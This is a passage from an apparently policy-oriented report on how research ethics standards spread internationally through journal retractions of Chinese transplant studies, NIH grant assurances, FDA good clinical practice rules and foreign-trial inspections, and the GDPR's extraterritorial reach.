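One journal's findings about a hospital in Guangzhou did little to help another journal. In July 2019, *PLOS ONE* retracted a liver study from the First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University. *Retraction* (2019) reports that the study's authors had said most organs transplanted there from 2004 to 2008 came from executed prisoners. Seven years later, in July 2026, a European transplant journal retracted a paper on emergency liver transplants at the same hospital between 2006 and 2010, after the authors and the hospital had ignored several requests for details of the donors.

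### Checking consent from a distance

Journals can check a trial's registration in a public, dated registry, but a donor's consent is recorded on a form in a hospital file in another country, signed by someone now dead or by a relative. Privacy rules protect the names, and the hospital that keeps the file would be at fault if the form were false. Even a genuine signature cannot prove that a person in custody was free to refuse.

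Other *PLOS ONE* notices from 2019 show the limits of what an editor can check. One paper declared that no organs came from executed prisoners and that every donor or family had consented in writing, but the August *Retraction* records that its authors supplied no documents when the journal asked. A second team sent a letter from its hospital's transplant ethics committee approving the donations, but no donor consent forms. A third team did send donor consent forms but, according to the November *Retraction*, still could not clarify where the organs came from or how the donors had died. Its first author said the team had taken no part in procuring organs, which is plausible for laboratory researchers but leaves the editor with nobody to question.

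Editors therefore rely on indirect checks, such as comparing the number of transplants in a paper with the number of available donors. In 2017 Rogers challenged a *Liver International* paper that reported 564 liver transplants, all supposedly from voluntary donors whose hearts had stopped. In the United States, surgeons recovered a usable liver from about 30% of such donors. At that rate, 564 livers would have required roughly 1,880 donors, according to Quartz's *A Chinese medical study is being retracted*. China had reported only 2,326 voluntary donations nationwide from 2011 to 2014. The estimate depends heavily on the 30% rate, but even if every donor had yielded a usable liver, this one hospital would have used about a quarter of the country's reported donors.

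Journals can also check when transplants took place. In August 2026 *Molecular Oncology* retracted a study of liver patients treated from 2002 to 2007, partly because all the transplants predated China's voluntary donation programme. The editors also found duplicated data, according to *RETRACTION* (2026).

Neither check works well on recent transplants, because China now reports thousands of voluntary donors a year. Authors have also learned what to declare. *Novel scoring system to predict futile liver transplantation by multiterm outcomes*, a 2025 study of transplants from 2015 to 2021, expressly excludes organs from people "subjected to capital punishment". *Preoperative CT-derived skeletal muscle phenotypes, postoperative complication burden, and long-term survival*, a September 2026 paper from a military hospital in Fuzhou, describes how families consent and how an ethics committee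 reviews each donation. The committee and the team that procured the organs both belong to the hospital. The journals have changed what authors write, but an editor still cannot tell from such statements whether they are true.

### The 2015 reform

On 3 December 2014 Huang Jiefu, a former vice-minister of health, announced that from 1 January 2015 China would use only voluntarily donated organs. Nashan and colleagues present this as the end of a decade of work. After a commitment in 2005 to stop using prisoners' organs, the government cut the number of transplant hospitals from more than 600 to 164 by 2007, began piloting voluntary donation in 2010 and made organ trading a crime in 2011. In 2013 it required hospitals to allocate every organ from a deceased volunteer through a national computer system. Since May 2024, a regulation has required an ethics committee to approve each organ removal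 by a two-thirds majority and barred doctors involved in transplants from declaring the donor dead. China reported 6,744 deceased donors in 2024.

Critics noticed early that no law barred prisoners from donating. *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* (2015) warned of an "open back door", because a death-row prisoner could still "voluntarily donate". Nashan and colleagues agree that prisoners keep the legal right to consent, but argue that the procedures exclude them in practice. Donors must die in a hospital intensive care unit, whereas executions take place at sites tied to courts or detention facilities.

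They also cite the WMA's 2024 resolution as international recognition that the practice has ended. The resolution quotes a Chinese Medical Association statement about the 2015 prohibition without endorsing it, and condemns improper procurement from prisoners in all nations.

The evidence against the official account varies in strength. In *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data*, Robertson, Hinde and Lavee (2019) found that the published national donor totals followed a simple quadratic curve almost exactly. Real donor counts depend on deaths and family decisions and rarely fit a curve so closely, so the researchers concluded that officials had falsified the data. If they are right, the totals cannot be used as proof of reform, but the falsification would not show who the donors were.

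Waiting times bear more directly on that. The American Public Health Association's policy *Building a Public Health Response to Organ Transplant Abuse in China* (2021) cites many reported waits of a day or less after 2017, and describes an Australian senator who was told in November 2016 that $150,000 would buy a new liver in Shanghai the following week. A very short wait can result from luck or medical urgency, but a promise made in advance is harder to explain, because the seller would have to know when a donor was going to die. However, the senator's story is an anecdote, and the promise came from someone offering a sale.

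Other accusations concern mainly the past. Robertson and Lavee identified 71 Chinese papers whose surgical details implied that doctors had removed hearts or lungs before the donors were properly dead. BioEdge reported that they had no eyewitnesses and that most donors between 1980 and 2015 were prisoners. Cook (2026) reports in *Doctors Linked to Unethical Organ Procurements Remain Active in China* that more than 100 doctors implicated in such procurements are still practising, though this bears more on accountability than on where organs come from now. In 2019 an unofficial people's tribunal in London went further. Its chairman, the British lawyer Geoffrey Nice, called China "a criminal state" over forced organ harvesting, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *Red flags of China's organ transplant abuse*. Campaigners allege that the victims include prisoners of conscience who were never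 sentenced to death, but executed convicts are the only prisoners whose organs China has acknowledged using.

Consent can also fail when the donor is not a prisoner. *Amid Scandals, Can China's New Organ Transplant System Work?* (ChinaFile, 2013) cites a 2013 *People's Daily* report that a Red Cross donation coordinator had threatened to remove a critically injured patient's breathing machine if the family kept refusing to donate. Nashan and colleagues describe a case from Anhui province in which doctors removed a woman's liver and kidney under a sham donation and six medical workers went to jail. They offer the case as proof of oversight, but the fraud came to light because the woman's son noticed in 2018 that the paperwork lacked a serial number and a stamp, which a foreign editor would have had no reason to spot.

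### Why China changed its policy

Chinese officials made their commitment in 2005, before The Transplantation Society's policy and the WMA's first resolution on the subject in May 2006. This timing favours the explanation that reformers inside the health ministry drove the change, though foreign scrutiny had begun by 2001. Chinese researchers stress the role of reputation. *The general public new views on deceased organ donation in China* (2020) says that criticism from abroad threatened the development of transplantation and that the government reformed the system to resolve the issue. Foreign critics who doubt the reform still say that international condemnation helped bring about the 2014 announcement.

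These explanations are compatible. Jeremy Chapman, a past president of The Transplantation Society, argued in *China and the organ trade* (2013) for unwavering public opposition and for helping people in China who were building ethical programmes. Public pressure can make it easier for reformers to defend changes at home, as loan conditions do for some finance ministries.

Journals' refusal to publish papers probably contributed least to the reform. Rejected manuscripts aren't made public, so nobody can count them, but the 2019 review found that two years after the reform, journals were still publishing papers with no information about the donors. The voluntary donation pilot had also begun in 2010, a year before the call in *The Lancet* for a boycott.

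## American rules on human subjects: carried by research grants

A research funder can set its conditions before the first patient enrols and withhold the money until the researchers agree, whereas journal editors see a study only after it is finished. NIH is the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and foreign hospitals and universities that share its grants for research on people must follow American rules.

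The American rules grew out of a study in which the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972. It didn't tell the men what they had, and it left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure. A press report exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions seeking federal health research money to have an ethics committee and created a commission to work out the underlying principles. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which NIH belongs, and 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule. Under it, an ethics committee must approve a study before it starts, and researchers must normally obtain each participant's informed consent.

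### The Federalwide Assurance

If a teaching hospital in Lima wants to join an NIH-funded tuberculosis trial, its president or director general signs a Federalwide Assurance, a written promise to follow the Common Rule in research on people that federal agencies run or fund. The hospital files the form with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rule within HHS, and promises to rely only on ethics committees registered with that office. A hospital without its own committee can use another institution's under a written agreement. The assurance lasts five years and covers every federally funded study at the hospital. Agencies can check that the hospital has one before it spends HHS money on such research.

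The duty applies to each institution "engaged" in the research. HHS counts a hospital as engaged if its staff obtain consent, collect data from participants or handle identifiable private information for the study. A clinic that only tells patients how to contact the researchers is not engaged. The Common Rule does not override foreign laws that give participants extra protection, so the hospital in Lima may have to satisfy both American and Peruvian requirements.

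The Type 1 Diabetes Genetics Consortium, which collected samples in many countries, tried to spare its local investigators this work. According to *Biobanking, consent, and commercialization in international genetics research*, it hoped to pay them through four centres that already held assurances, in Melbourne, Copenhagen, Seattle and Cambridge. HHS ruled that each investigator still had to affiliate with a local institution that held one. The consortium then trained staff at the four centres to guide investigators through OHRP's website. Local review was still required, but investigators whose own institutions lacked a working ethics committee could affiliate with another institution in their country if its committee agreed to oversee them.

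OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, the supporting statement for a revision of the form, reports that 12,533 institutions held active assurances on 27 February 2025. That was about 1,000 fewer than in the previous approval period, but more than the 9,395 reported for 2008 in HHS's *Supporting Statement for the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*. The 2025 total combines American and foreign institutions, so the foreign share is uncertain. The *International analysis of institutional review boards* (2008) gives some idea of the geographical reach, covering 1,326 ethics committees registered with OHRP in 113 countries.

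### The power to accept foreign rules

Section 46.101(h) of the Common Rule, in the HHS regulations, allows the head of a federal department to let a foreign institution follow its usual procedures instead of the American ones if they protect participants at least as well. Until a 2018 revision, the regulation gave the example of an institution that followed guidelines consistent with the Declaration of Helsinki.

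In 2001 a presidential advisory commission on bioethics heard from American and foreign researchers who had struggled to apply the Common Rule abroad. Some found the paperwork tedious and doubted that it protected anyone, and some preferred international standards so that the United States would not appear to impose its regulations on other countries. The commission recommended that the government set criteria for recognising foreign systems, and a bill in Congress would have required OHRP to publish a list of countries with substantially equivalent protections.

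HHS's *Report of the Equivalent Protections Working Group* (2003) proposed a way to judge whether a foreign institution's protections were equivalent to those of the Common Rule. The Common Rule consists mostly of procedures, such as who must sit on a committee and how long it must keep its records. It doesn't list the protections these procedures are supposed to provide, so the working group inferred seven, including an independent committee with enough authority, closer review of riskier studies, and voluntary participation after adequate disclosure. A foreign institution would have to provide all seven but could choose its own methods.

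The group gave signed consent forms as an example. People in some developing countries may find it intimidating to sign an official document. A foreign institution might let its ethics committee decide when to require a signature, and HHS could still accept its procedures if they ensured in other ways that people understood the study and joined freely.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), the foreign aid agency that closed in 2025, already used a looser test. It judged a foreign system as a whole and did not require each component to match the American one. It looked for a properly constituted ethics committee, a meaningful assessment of risks and benefits, and meaningful informed consent. It also accepted research that followed standards set by United Nations agencies.

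In March 2005 HHS published *Protection of Human Subjects, Proposed Criteria for Determinations of Equivalent Protection* to request public comment on the working group's criteria, without endorsing or rejecting them. Among other questions, HHS asked whether to assess institutions one at a time or to assess national and international standards on which many institutions could rely. Under the second approach, a single decision could have covered every hospital in a country. HHS also noted that since 1991 no department had published a formal finding of equivalence in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

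The following year HHS clarified its existing policy. The assurance form for foreign institutions listed several ethical standards that they could promise to follow, and some institutions may have concluded that they could follow one of these instead of the Common Rule. HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2006) explained that they could not. Even if a hospital chose a standard that did not require yearly review of ongoing studies, its ethics committee still had to review HHS-funded research every year, because the American regulations then required it. HHS had not recognised any other standard as equivalent, and it called its position "the most ethically defensible". Other federal departments could decide differently.

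HHS does not appear to have accepted any country's rules since. It reviewed its web page on equivalent protections in March 2026, and the latest document listed there is the 2006 notice. Under its guidance on assurances, American requirements still apply to foreign institutions unless OHRP finds another standard equivalent. USAID's policy comes closest to an exception, but it recognised the standards of UN agencies, not those of a particular country.

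There is a reasonable case for HHS's refusal to recognise national systems. OHRP's international programme aims to give people abroad in HHS-funded studies the same protection as participants in the United States, and a single rule is easier to apply than separate judgments about more than a hundred legal systems. But the refusal also weakens the rule's influence on foreign law. If HHS recognised national systems, a government could spare its hospitals some duplicate procedures by bringing its own law up to the American standard. Without recognition, improving the law doesn't bring that benefit, so the pressure to meet the standard falls on individual institutions.

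### Ethics committees abroad

More African countries appear to have research ethics committees now than in the early 2000s. In 2005, *Status of national research bioethics committees in the WHO African region* reported that 18 of the 28 countries that answered a survey had a national committee and 10 had none. In 2021, *The state of health research governance in Africa* found ethics committees in all 35 countries it counted. Of these, 24 also had committees below the national level, in institutions and health services.

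The two studies covered different countries and asked slightly different questions. Six of the ten countries without a national committee in the first study, including Malawi and Mauritania, have committees in the second. The other four, including Chad and Togo, are not in the second study. Eighteen countries did not answer the 2005 survey, and those with the weakest systems may have been the least likely to reply.

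It is harder to say how much of this growth came from American grants. The Declaration of Helsinki and the rules for company-run drug trials also call for committee review. Committees also exist where American money can have had little influence. In a 2009 survey, 15 of 17 responding countries reported a national ethics committee, according to *Capacity mapping of national ethics committees in the Eastern Mediterranean Region*. They included Iran, Sudan and Syria, which were all under US sanctions at the time. A better test would be whether committees appeared sooner in countries that depended more on NIH money, similar to Perkins and Neumayer's comparison of emission limits with the destination of car exports.

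OHRP's *International Compilation of Human Research Standards* lists more than 1,000 laws, regulations and guidelines from 131 countries and from international organisations. Some governments may have written theirs partly to prepare local researchers for American grants, but the list is not evidence of their motives. By 2008, HHS named the national guidelines of Canada and India on its form for foreign institutions, but following them did not replace compliance with the Common Rule.

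Grants have a clearer effect on particular institutions, which have to change their practices to meet the conditions on the money. An institution with an assurance has to make sure its investigators understand the American requirements, which gives it a reason to train them. *Research Ethics Training in Peru* presents this duty as part of the background to its training programme. In the diabetes consortium, investigators had to find an institution with an assurance and a committee willing to oversee them.

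### Whether the committees work

A signed assurance shows that an institution has promised to comply. OHRP warns on its website that approval means only that it has received the documents that make up the commitment, not that it has determined the institution is complying. OHRP now estimates that reading the terms and completing the form takes about 20 minutes.

The surveys of African and Eastern Mediterranean countries mostly counted committees, which does not show how carefully those committees review research. Staffing gives a rough indication of how much work they can do. In the 2008 international analysis, the most common arrangement was one full-time staff member, found in 40% of registered committees. One employee may be enough for a committee that reviews ten studies a year, but would struggle to visit research sites or check consent forms for hundreds.

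Even a well-staffed committee can miss the main ethical problem. The committees that approved the Chinese transplant studies may have missed it by considering only the recipients.

OHRP is in a stronger position than a journal editor because the institution has made a legal commitment and must give federal officials access to its committee's records. OHRP can also investigate allegations, but a patient in a rural clinic may not know that an office in Maryland accepts them. The threat of losing the grant therefore works best against missing paperwork, which officials can check from a desk, and less well against poor review.

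### Research that the grants do not cover

The assurance covers only federally funded research. If the Lima hospital runs 20 studies and American agencies pay for one, it must follow the Common Rule in that one. In the other 19, it follows Peruvian law and any conditions their funders set. This is the grant equivalent of differentiation, and it takes little extra work because a hospital already keeps a separate file and budget for each study.

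A hospital may still apply one procedure to all 20 studies, since it can save effort by reusing its committee, trained members and standard consent form. The American rules would then spread in practice to studies that the American government does not require them to cover. This seems likely in small institutions with a single committee, but the assurance figures cannot confirm it because they count institutions, not the studies they review.

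The assurance has also become narrower. HHS used to let American institutions tick a box to extend the Common Rule to all their research, and OHRP could then investigate studies that the government had not funded. Foreign institutions never had that option, but the older form required them, like American ones, to name the ethical principles that governed all their research.

OHRP proposed removing both parts in late 2024 and updated the form in March 2026. Institutions can still apply the Common Rule more widely as internal policy, but the assurance no longer brings that research under OHRP's oversight. One commenter on the proposal noted that the change could affect legal protections in states such as Virginia.

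The new form also no longer asks foreign institutions to name a procedural standard, such as good clinical practice or Canada's research ethics policy. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects*, an earlier version of the terms, required them to follow at least one from a list. For HHS-funded research the change mainly removes confusion, since institutions that named the Canadian policy still had to follow the American rules.

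### When the money moves

A funding condition stops binding an institution when the funding stops. In 2024 NIH issued about 3,700 subawards to foreign institutions, according to Eos' *NIH Bans U.S. Scientists from Funding New International Partnerships*. A subaward is the part of a grant that the winning institution passes to a partner. On 1 May 2025, NIH (2025) announced that it would stop issuing awards that included foreign subawards until it had a new structure for them. It said that some grant recipients had not accurately reported subawards of $30,000 or more and that the government needed, for national security, to track money sent abroad. Foreign institutions could still receive grants directly from NIH.

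The policy allowed NIH to renegotiate existing grants to move the work to the United States. If a project could not continue without its foreign partner, NIH and the recipient could agree to end it. Science|Business' *European research projects hit by halt to NIH sub-awards* reported that the decision affected more than a thousand foreign research partners and had already slowed some projects in Europe.

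In July, citing risks to patient safety, NIH (2025) made a temporary exception for studies with patients that were already under way. Its institutes could separate the foreign part of such a project and fund it through a supplement paid to a single foreign institution. In 2026, NIH (2026) replaced this measure with a permanent system that gives each foreign partner its own award, linked to the main grant.

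The new structure keeps the ethics condition for partners that stay. Under HHS guidance, an institution that receives an HHS award directly for research on people counts as engaged in that research, even if another institution does all the work with participants. The condition no longer applies to a foreign site once the project moves home or ends. The number of active assurances will lag behind this change, because a hospital that signed in 2024 can keep its assurance until 2029 without running any federally funded studies.

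American scientists may also become more cautious about working with foreign colleagues. In May 2026, NIH's *Reminder* (2026) restated that most co-authorship with foreign researchers counts as a foreign component of a grant, which recipients must report. It added that projects should generally not have foreign co-authors if their funding programme does not allow foreign components. NIH said it had increased oversight of foreign collaborations but had not changed the definition of a foreign component.

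According to *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, several grant holders said that NIH had asked them to remove papers with foreign co-authors from their annual progress reports. In 2017, 30% of papers from NIH-funded research had both American and foreign authors. A joint paper does not by itself bring a foreign hospital under the Common Rule, but scientists who avoid foreign co-authors have less reason to recruit patients at foreign hospitals, which then have less reason to sign an assurance.

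## Good clinical practice: carried by drug approval and multinational sponsors

A drug company that pays for its own trials can ignore the conditions attached to NIH grants, but it cannot sell a drug without a regulator's approval. The FDA accepts foreign trials as supporting evidence only if they followed good clinical practice, an international standard for running drug trials and recording their data. Regulators in the EU and Japan helped write the same standard. Hospitals elsewhere follow it when they run trials for a company that wants to sell in those markets.

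### One trial in twelve countries

Suppose a company wants approval for a new heart drug in the United States, the EU and Japan. It recruits the 6,000 patients it needs at 200 hospitals in twelve countries, which is quicker than using one country and often cheaper. The company is the trial's sponsor, meaning that it starts, pays for and is responsible for the trial. It writes one protocol, the document that sets out who may join, what dose they receive, and what staff measure and when.

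A hospital in Lima that joins a multinational drug trial agrees to follow the protocol and good clinical practice. As under the Common Rule, the trial needs an ethics committee's approval and each patient's informed consent. The sponsor sends monitors to compare the hospital's reported figures with its patient files, and a regulator may send inspectors. The hospital accepts these requirements even if Peruvian law requires less, and it must still follow any stricter Peruvian rules.

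The sponsor has little reason to run the trial less strictly in Lima, because it will pool all 6,000 patients in one analysis and submit it to three regulators. If the FDA finds a hospital's records unreliable, it can disqualify data the company has already paid for, whether from one patient, one hospital or the whole trial. In Bradford's terms, the trial is non-divisible. The company could still run a separate, looser trial of a drug that it does not plan to sell in the strict markets.

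### How regulators and companies wrote the standard

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), formerly the International Conference on Harmonisation, began as a joint project of the drug regulators and pharmaceutical industries of the United States, the EU and Japan. It released a draft standard for comment in April 1995, according to the document history in ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), and issued the final version, E6, in 1996. The FDA adopted E6 as guidance in 1997.

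The European Medicines Agency explains in *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* that a shared standard helps regulators accept each other's trial results. Companies avoid repeating a trial for each market, and regulators receive results in a form they can check.

ICH amended E6 in 2016 and published a full revision, E6(R3), in January 2025. The revision encourages sponsors to focus their checks on the parts of a trial where errors would matter most. Its main part took effect in the EU in July 2025, and an annex on newer designs, such as trials that use data from routine medical care, will follow in January 2027. The United Kingdom put the principles of E6(R3) into its trial legislation, which took full effect in April 2026, according to the government guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*.

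A regulator that accepts foreign data still makes its own decision about the drug. Patients' genes, diets and usual treatments can differ between countries, so a 1998 ICH standard, E5, explains when a company needs an extra "bridging" study to show that results from one region apply in another. Applied Clinical Trials' *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny* reports an FDA official's view that the sponsor has to show that foreign results apply to American patients.

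Regulators also do not rely on each other to check compliance. When the FDA revised its rule on foreign studies, one commenter suggested that a sponsor should only have to show that its trial took place in a country whose law required good clinical practice, as EU law did. The FDA declined and kept its own requirements for documents and inspections. For grants, HHS has likewise not recognised any national system as equivalent to the Common Rule.

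### The dispute over the Declaration of Helsinki

The FDA had previously relied on the Declaration of Helsinki, which the WMA adopted in 1964. From 1975 it required studies conducted outside the United States to comply with the Declaration, according to UNC Bioethics.

By the time the FDA replaced the requirement, it covered foreign trials run without an investigational new drug application. Companies file this application before testing an unapproved drug in the United States, and the FDA then has 30 days to object. A trial held entirely abroad does not need one, so the FDA may first learn of it when the results arrive. Sponsors of these trials had to follow the Declaration or the host country's law, whichever protected participants better.

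In 2000 the WMA revised the Declaration. Paragraph 29 of the new version said that researchers should test a new treatment against the best current one and allowed placebos where no proven treatment existed. Paragraph 30 said that once a study ended, every patient in it should have access to the best treatment it had identified.

The placebo dispute is partly scientific. If the new heart drug performs as well as an established one, both may work, or the trial may have been unable to detect a difference. A placebo group helps settle which is true, usually with fewer patients. But patients in that group go without a treatment known to help. Companies may find it easier to recruit such patients in countries where few people can afford the established drug, so the critics were most concerned about poor countries.

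The FDA set out its objections in *Human Subject Protection* (2008). American law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the agency argued that paragraph 29 would impose a different standard for designing trials. It regarded access to treatment after a trial as a matter of health care policy outside its mission.

In 2001 the FDA said that its regulation referred to the 1989 version of the Declaration. In June 2004 it proposed replacing the reference with a requirement to follow good clinical practice. It received 32 comments and published the final rule in April 2008. The rule took effect on 27 October 2008.

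The FDA gave two main reasons. The Declaration says that enrolling people in badly run trials is unethical, but it doesn't explain how to run a trial well, whereas E6 sets out who must monitor a trial and report side effects. The WMA could also change the Declaration without the FDA's agreement. Each time it did, the agency would have to revise its regulation or keep citing an outdated text, as it was already doing.

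The campaign group Public Citizen opposed the change in its *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki*. The group pointed out that the WMA's 82 national medical associations voted on amendments, whereas six parties, three regulators and three industries, negotiated the ICH standards. The FDA replied that 27 countries took part in ICH, that the World Health Organization observed, and that anyone could comment on drafts. But 25 of the 27 were EU members and the other two were the United States and Japan, so the developing countries where critics feared abuse had no seat.

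Public Citizen also questioned the FDA's argument about control. It pointed out that the FDA had already shown later amendments did not bind it by citing only the 1989 text, and that ICH could revise its standard too. The FDA could answer the second objection better, because it wrote its own definition of good clinical practice into the regulation instead of incorporating E6.

Several commenters suggested requiring both texts, and some noted that international studies had complied with both in the past. The FDA replied that a reference to the Declaration would add no protection. That is hard to accept for the duties in the Declaration that the FDA's own definition leaves out.

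### The duties that dropped out

The table compares the 2000 Declaration with the FDA's rule on foreign studies from October 2008.

| Duty | Declaration, 2000 version | FDA rule on foreign studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee approval and informed consent | Required | Required, with documentation |
| Testing against the best current treatment | Required where a proven treatment exists | Not included |
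| Access to the best treatment after the trial | Required | Not included |
| Benefit to the local community | Required | Not included |
| Publishing results | Required | Left to a 2007 law that covers some trials |
| Conflicts of interest | Addressed | Left to separate FDA disclosure rules |
| Describing how the sponsor monitored the trial | Not included | Required |

The FDA's regulation never gave force to the 2000 versions of the Declaration of Helsinki's provisions on placebos and access after the trial, because it referred specifically to the 1989 text. The 2008 rule ended any chance of that changing.

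The FDA also dropped its requirement that trials follow the host country's law where that law was more protective. Critics said the FDA could now accept data collected illegally. The agency answered that the host country could stop an illegal trial and that E6 tells sponsors to obey local law. However, the FDA's rule does not require sponsors to comply with E6, so a host country with a weak regulator has lost some support.

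The Declaration still has an indirect influence, because the first principle of E6, in the version the FDA cited, is that trials should follow ethical principles that originate in the Declaration. E6(R3) also partly restores some of the missing duties by encouraging sponsors to register trials and report results, which medical journals and American law were already pressing them to do.

A sponsor that wants its drug approved has a stronger reason to perform some duties than others. The FDA may reject the data if consent forms are missing or a hospital has invented patients, so the sponsor has its own reasons to pay for monitors and careful records. The data are just as good if patients lose access to the drug after the trial, so continued treatment depends on a separate rule or the sponsor's conscience.

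### China's version

China was not among the parties that wrote the 1996 standard, but its drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), has applied the revised version, E6(R3), in full to trials since 31 March 2026. In June, four Chinese agencies issued a new national regulation on good clinical practice, which took effect on 1 September.

The new regulation has 54 articles, down from 83 in the 2020 version. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China on the Move* (2026), the agencies removed the chapters on trial protocols, on the brochure that tells investigators about the drug, and on essential documents. E6(R3) already covers these subjects. A sponsor that reads only the Chinese regulation will therefore miss some of its obligations. This is an unusually direct way for an international standard to spread into national law, since the national regulation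 is incomplete without the international text.

In its *Question and Answer Document on Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026), China's drug regulator, the NMPA, links the revision to the country's growing share of global drug research. It also notes that it helped to develop E6(R3), so China was not simply copying a foreign rule. Commercial motives fit this account, since Chinese trial data are worth more if foreign regulators accept them. Janet Woodcock, a former acting head of the FDA, said in Shanghai in June 2026 that the world's reliance on such data depends on the rigour of the work.

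China kept or added requirements of its own. Article 4 of NMPA's *Good Clinical Practice for Drug Clinical Trials* (2026) requires trials to follow the principles of the Declaration of Helsinki, which the FDA had removed from its own rule. Consent forms may not ask participants to give up legal rights. Laboratories may run genetic and other tests on patients' samples only if the tests relate to the protocol the ethics committee approved.

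China now also uses drug approval to set conditions on trials abroad. Its 2026 regulations gave its practice of accepting overseas trial data a firmer legal basis than the 2018 guidance it had relied on, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating China's New 2026 Implementing Regulations of the Drug Administration Law* (2026). They also require drug development abroad to meet Chinese standards if the company intends to seek approval in China. Some lawyers infer that a trial held entirely in Europe could come under Chinese rules on consent and samples, but Chinese inspectors have not yet tested this reading.

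Fines for breaking the rules reach 2 million yuan in serious cases, but Greenberg Traurig considers rejection of the data the greater risk for a sponsor, as in the United States.

### Foreign data and few inspections

*Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials*, a 2010 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, covers the drugs and biologics (products such as vaccines) that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the 121 applications with usable information, 97 (80%) contained foreign data, and ten contained only foreign data.

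Foreign sites enrolled 78% of the participants. Without one Swedish trial of almost 83,000 people, the share falls to about 69%. For drugs alone, the share was 57%.

| Trial sites behind approvals in fiscal 2008 | Sites | Inspections | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,459 | 102 | 1.9% |
| Abroad | 6,485 | 45 | 0.7% |

The FDA inspected sites in 20 of the 72 countries involved, but none in Peru, which had the fourth-largest number of participants (13,628). For most sites, the agency's reviewers relied mainly on sponsors' assurances that they had followed good clinical practice, supported by descriptions of their procedures.

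These percentages understate the share of patients the inspections covered, because the FDA favoured sites that had enrolled many people. The agency also increased its foreign inspections of this kind for drugs, from fewer than 50 in 2000 to more than 100 in 2007 (Wechsler, 2008, *Global Trials Draw Regulatory Scrutiny*).

Recent figures do not show whether the 0.7% has risen. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 inspections of clinical investigators, 395 of them for the drug centre, but does not separate foreign from domestic visits or give the number of sites. Inspections of all kinds of research rose from about 650 in fiscal 2021, during the pandemic, to more than 1,000 in 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*.

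Meanwhile, clinical trials abroad have grown. China hosted fewer than 8% of the world's clinical trials in 2010 and had overtaken the United States in newly registered trials by 2020, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*.

Hayes (2025) reports in *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance* that FDA officials studied 2,386 inspections, in the United States and abroad, that the agency's drug centre requested while reviewing applications between 2017 and 2023. The share in which inspectors recorded possible violations fell from 23.5% to 10.4%, and only 0.3% of all the inspections led to a finding that required official action. The officials suggested that electronic records and remote monitoring had helped hospitals catch errors sooner. Beth Weinman, a former FDA lawyer, thought that fewer inspections and less experienced inspectors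 might better explain the trend.

Her doubts have some support. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the numbers of research inspections and inspectors had fallen since 2017. Inspectors also complained that the drug centre softened their recommended findings, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies*. FDA officials found that recommended and final findings usually matched, although more were downgraded during the pandemic.

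### Access to Chinese trial sites

In September 2026 the heads of the FDA's main medical centres wrote in *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect, especially without notice, and that the agency must be able to validate any data it relies on. They promised more foreign inspections, including of early safety trials. They told sponsors to treat a site that the FDA cannot inspect as "a material factor in their regulatory strategy".

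FDA inspectors can work in China, but their access is not certain. Before the FDA approved the cancer drug penpulimab in April 2025, its inspectors visited three investigators from a trial held entirely in China, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026). In November 2026 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party publicised a case in which the FDA could not inspect a trial site at a Chinese military hospital (*FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital*, 2026).

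After three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless it had recently audited the trial site. Such a rule would put great pressure on Chinese hospitals, but because the FDA inspects so few of them, it would also exclude data from many that follow the standard.

An inspector who is allowed in can check that a consent form exists and is dated before the first dose, but the form cannot show whether the person consented freely. The FDA's leaders worry about this in early trials run in places where political conditions or human rights abuses make free consent doubtful. Journal editors found the same problem with Chinese transplant papers.

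The agency denies that its tougher approach is protectionism. It has also proposed to halve the application fee for drugs with at least one early safety trial based in the United States after 1 October 2027. The discount would depend on the trial's location, regardless of how well companies' foreign sites protected patients.

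## European data protection law: carried by data transfers and global companies

The Food and Drug Administration can refuse trial data brought into the United States, while the European Union controls personal data leaving Europe, which gives foreign governments a reason to change their privacy laws. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also binds many foreign companies directly, giving them a reason to change their websites whatever their governments do.

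### Which companies the GDPR binds

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, set out when the GDPR applies to a website.

| | Visitors in the EU | Visitors outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **Website run from the EU** | Applies | Applies |
| **Website run from elsewhere** | Applies if the site targets or monitors people in the EU | Does not apply |

Regulators look at a foreign site's language, currency and marketing to decide whether it targets people in the EU. The GDPR covers a Toronto shop that advertises in German and quotes prices in euros, but probably not a Toronto bakery whose website someone in Berlin happens to open.

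The GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, applied to foreign companies only if they used equipment in the EU. Maximum fines under the directive ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the member state. Under the GDPR, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

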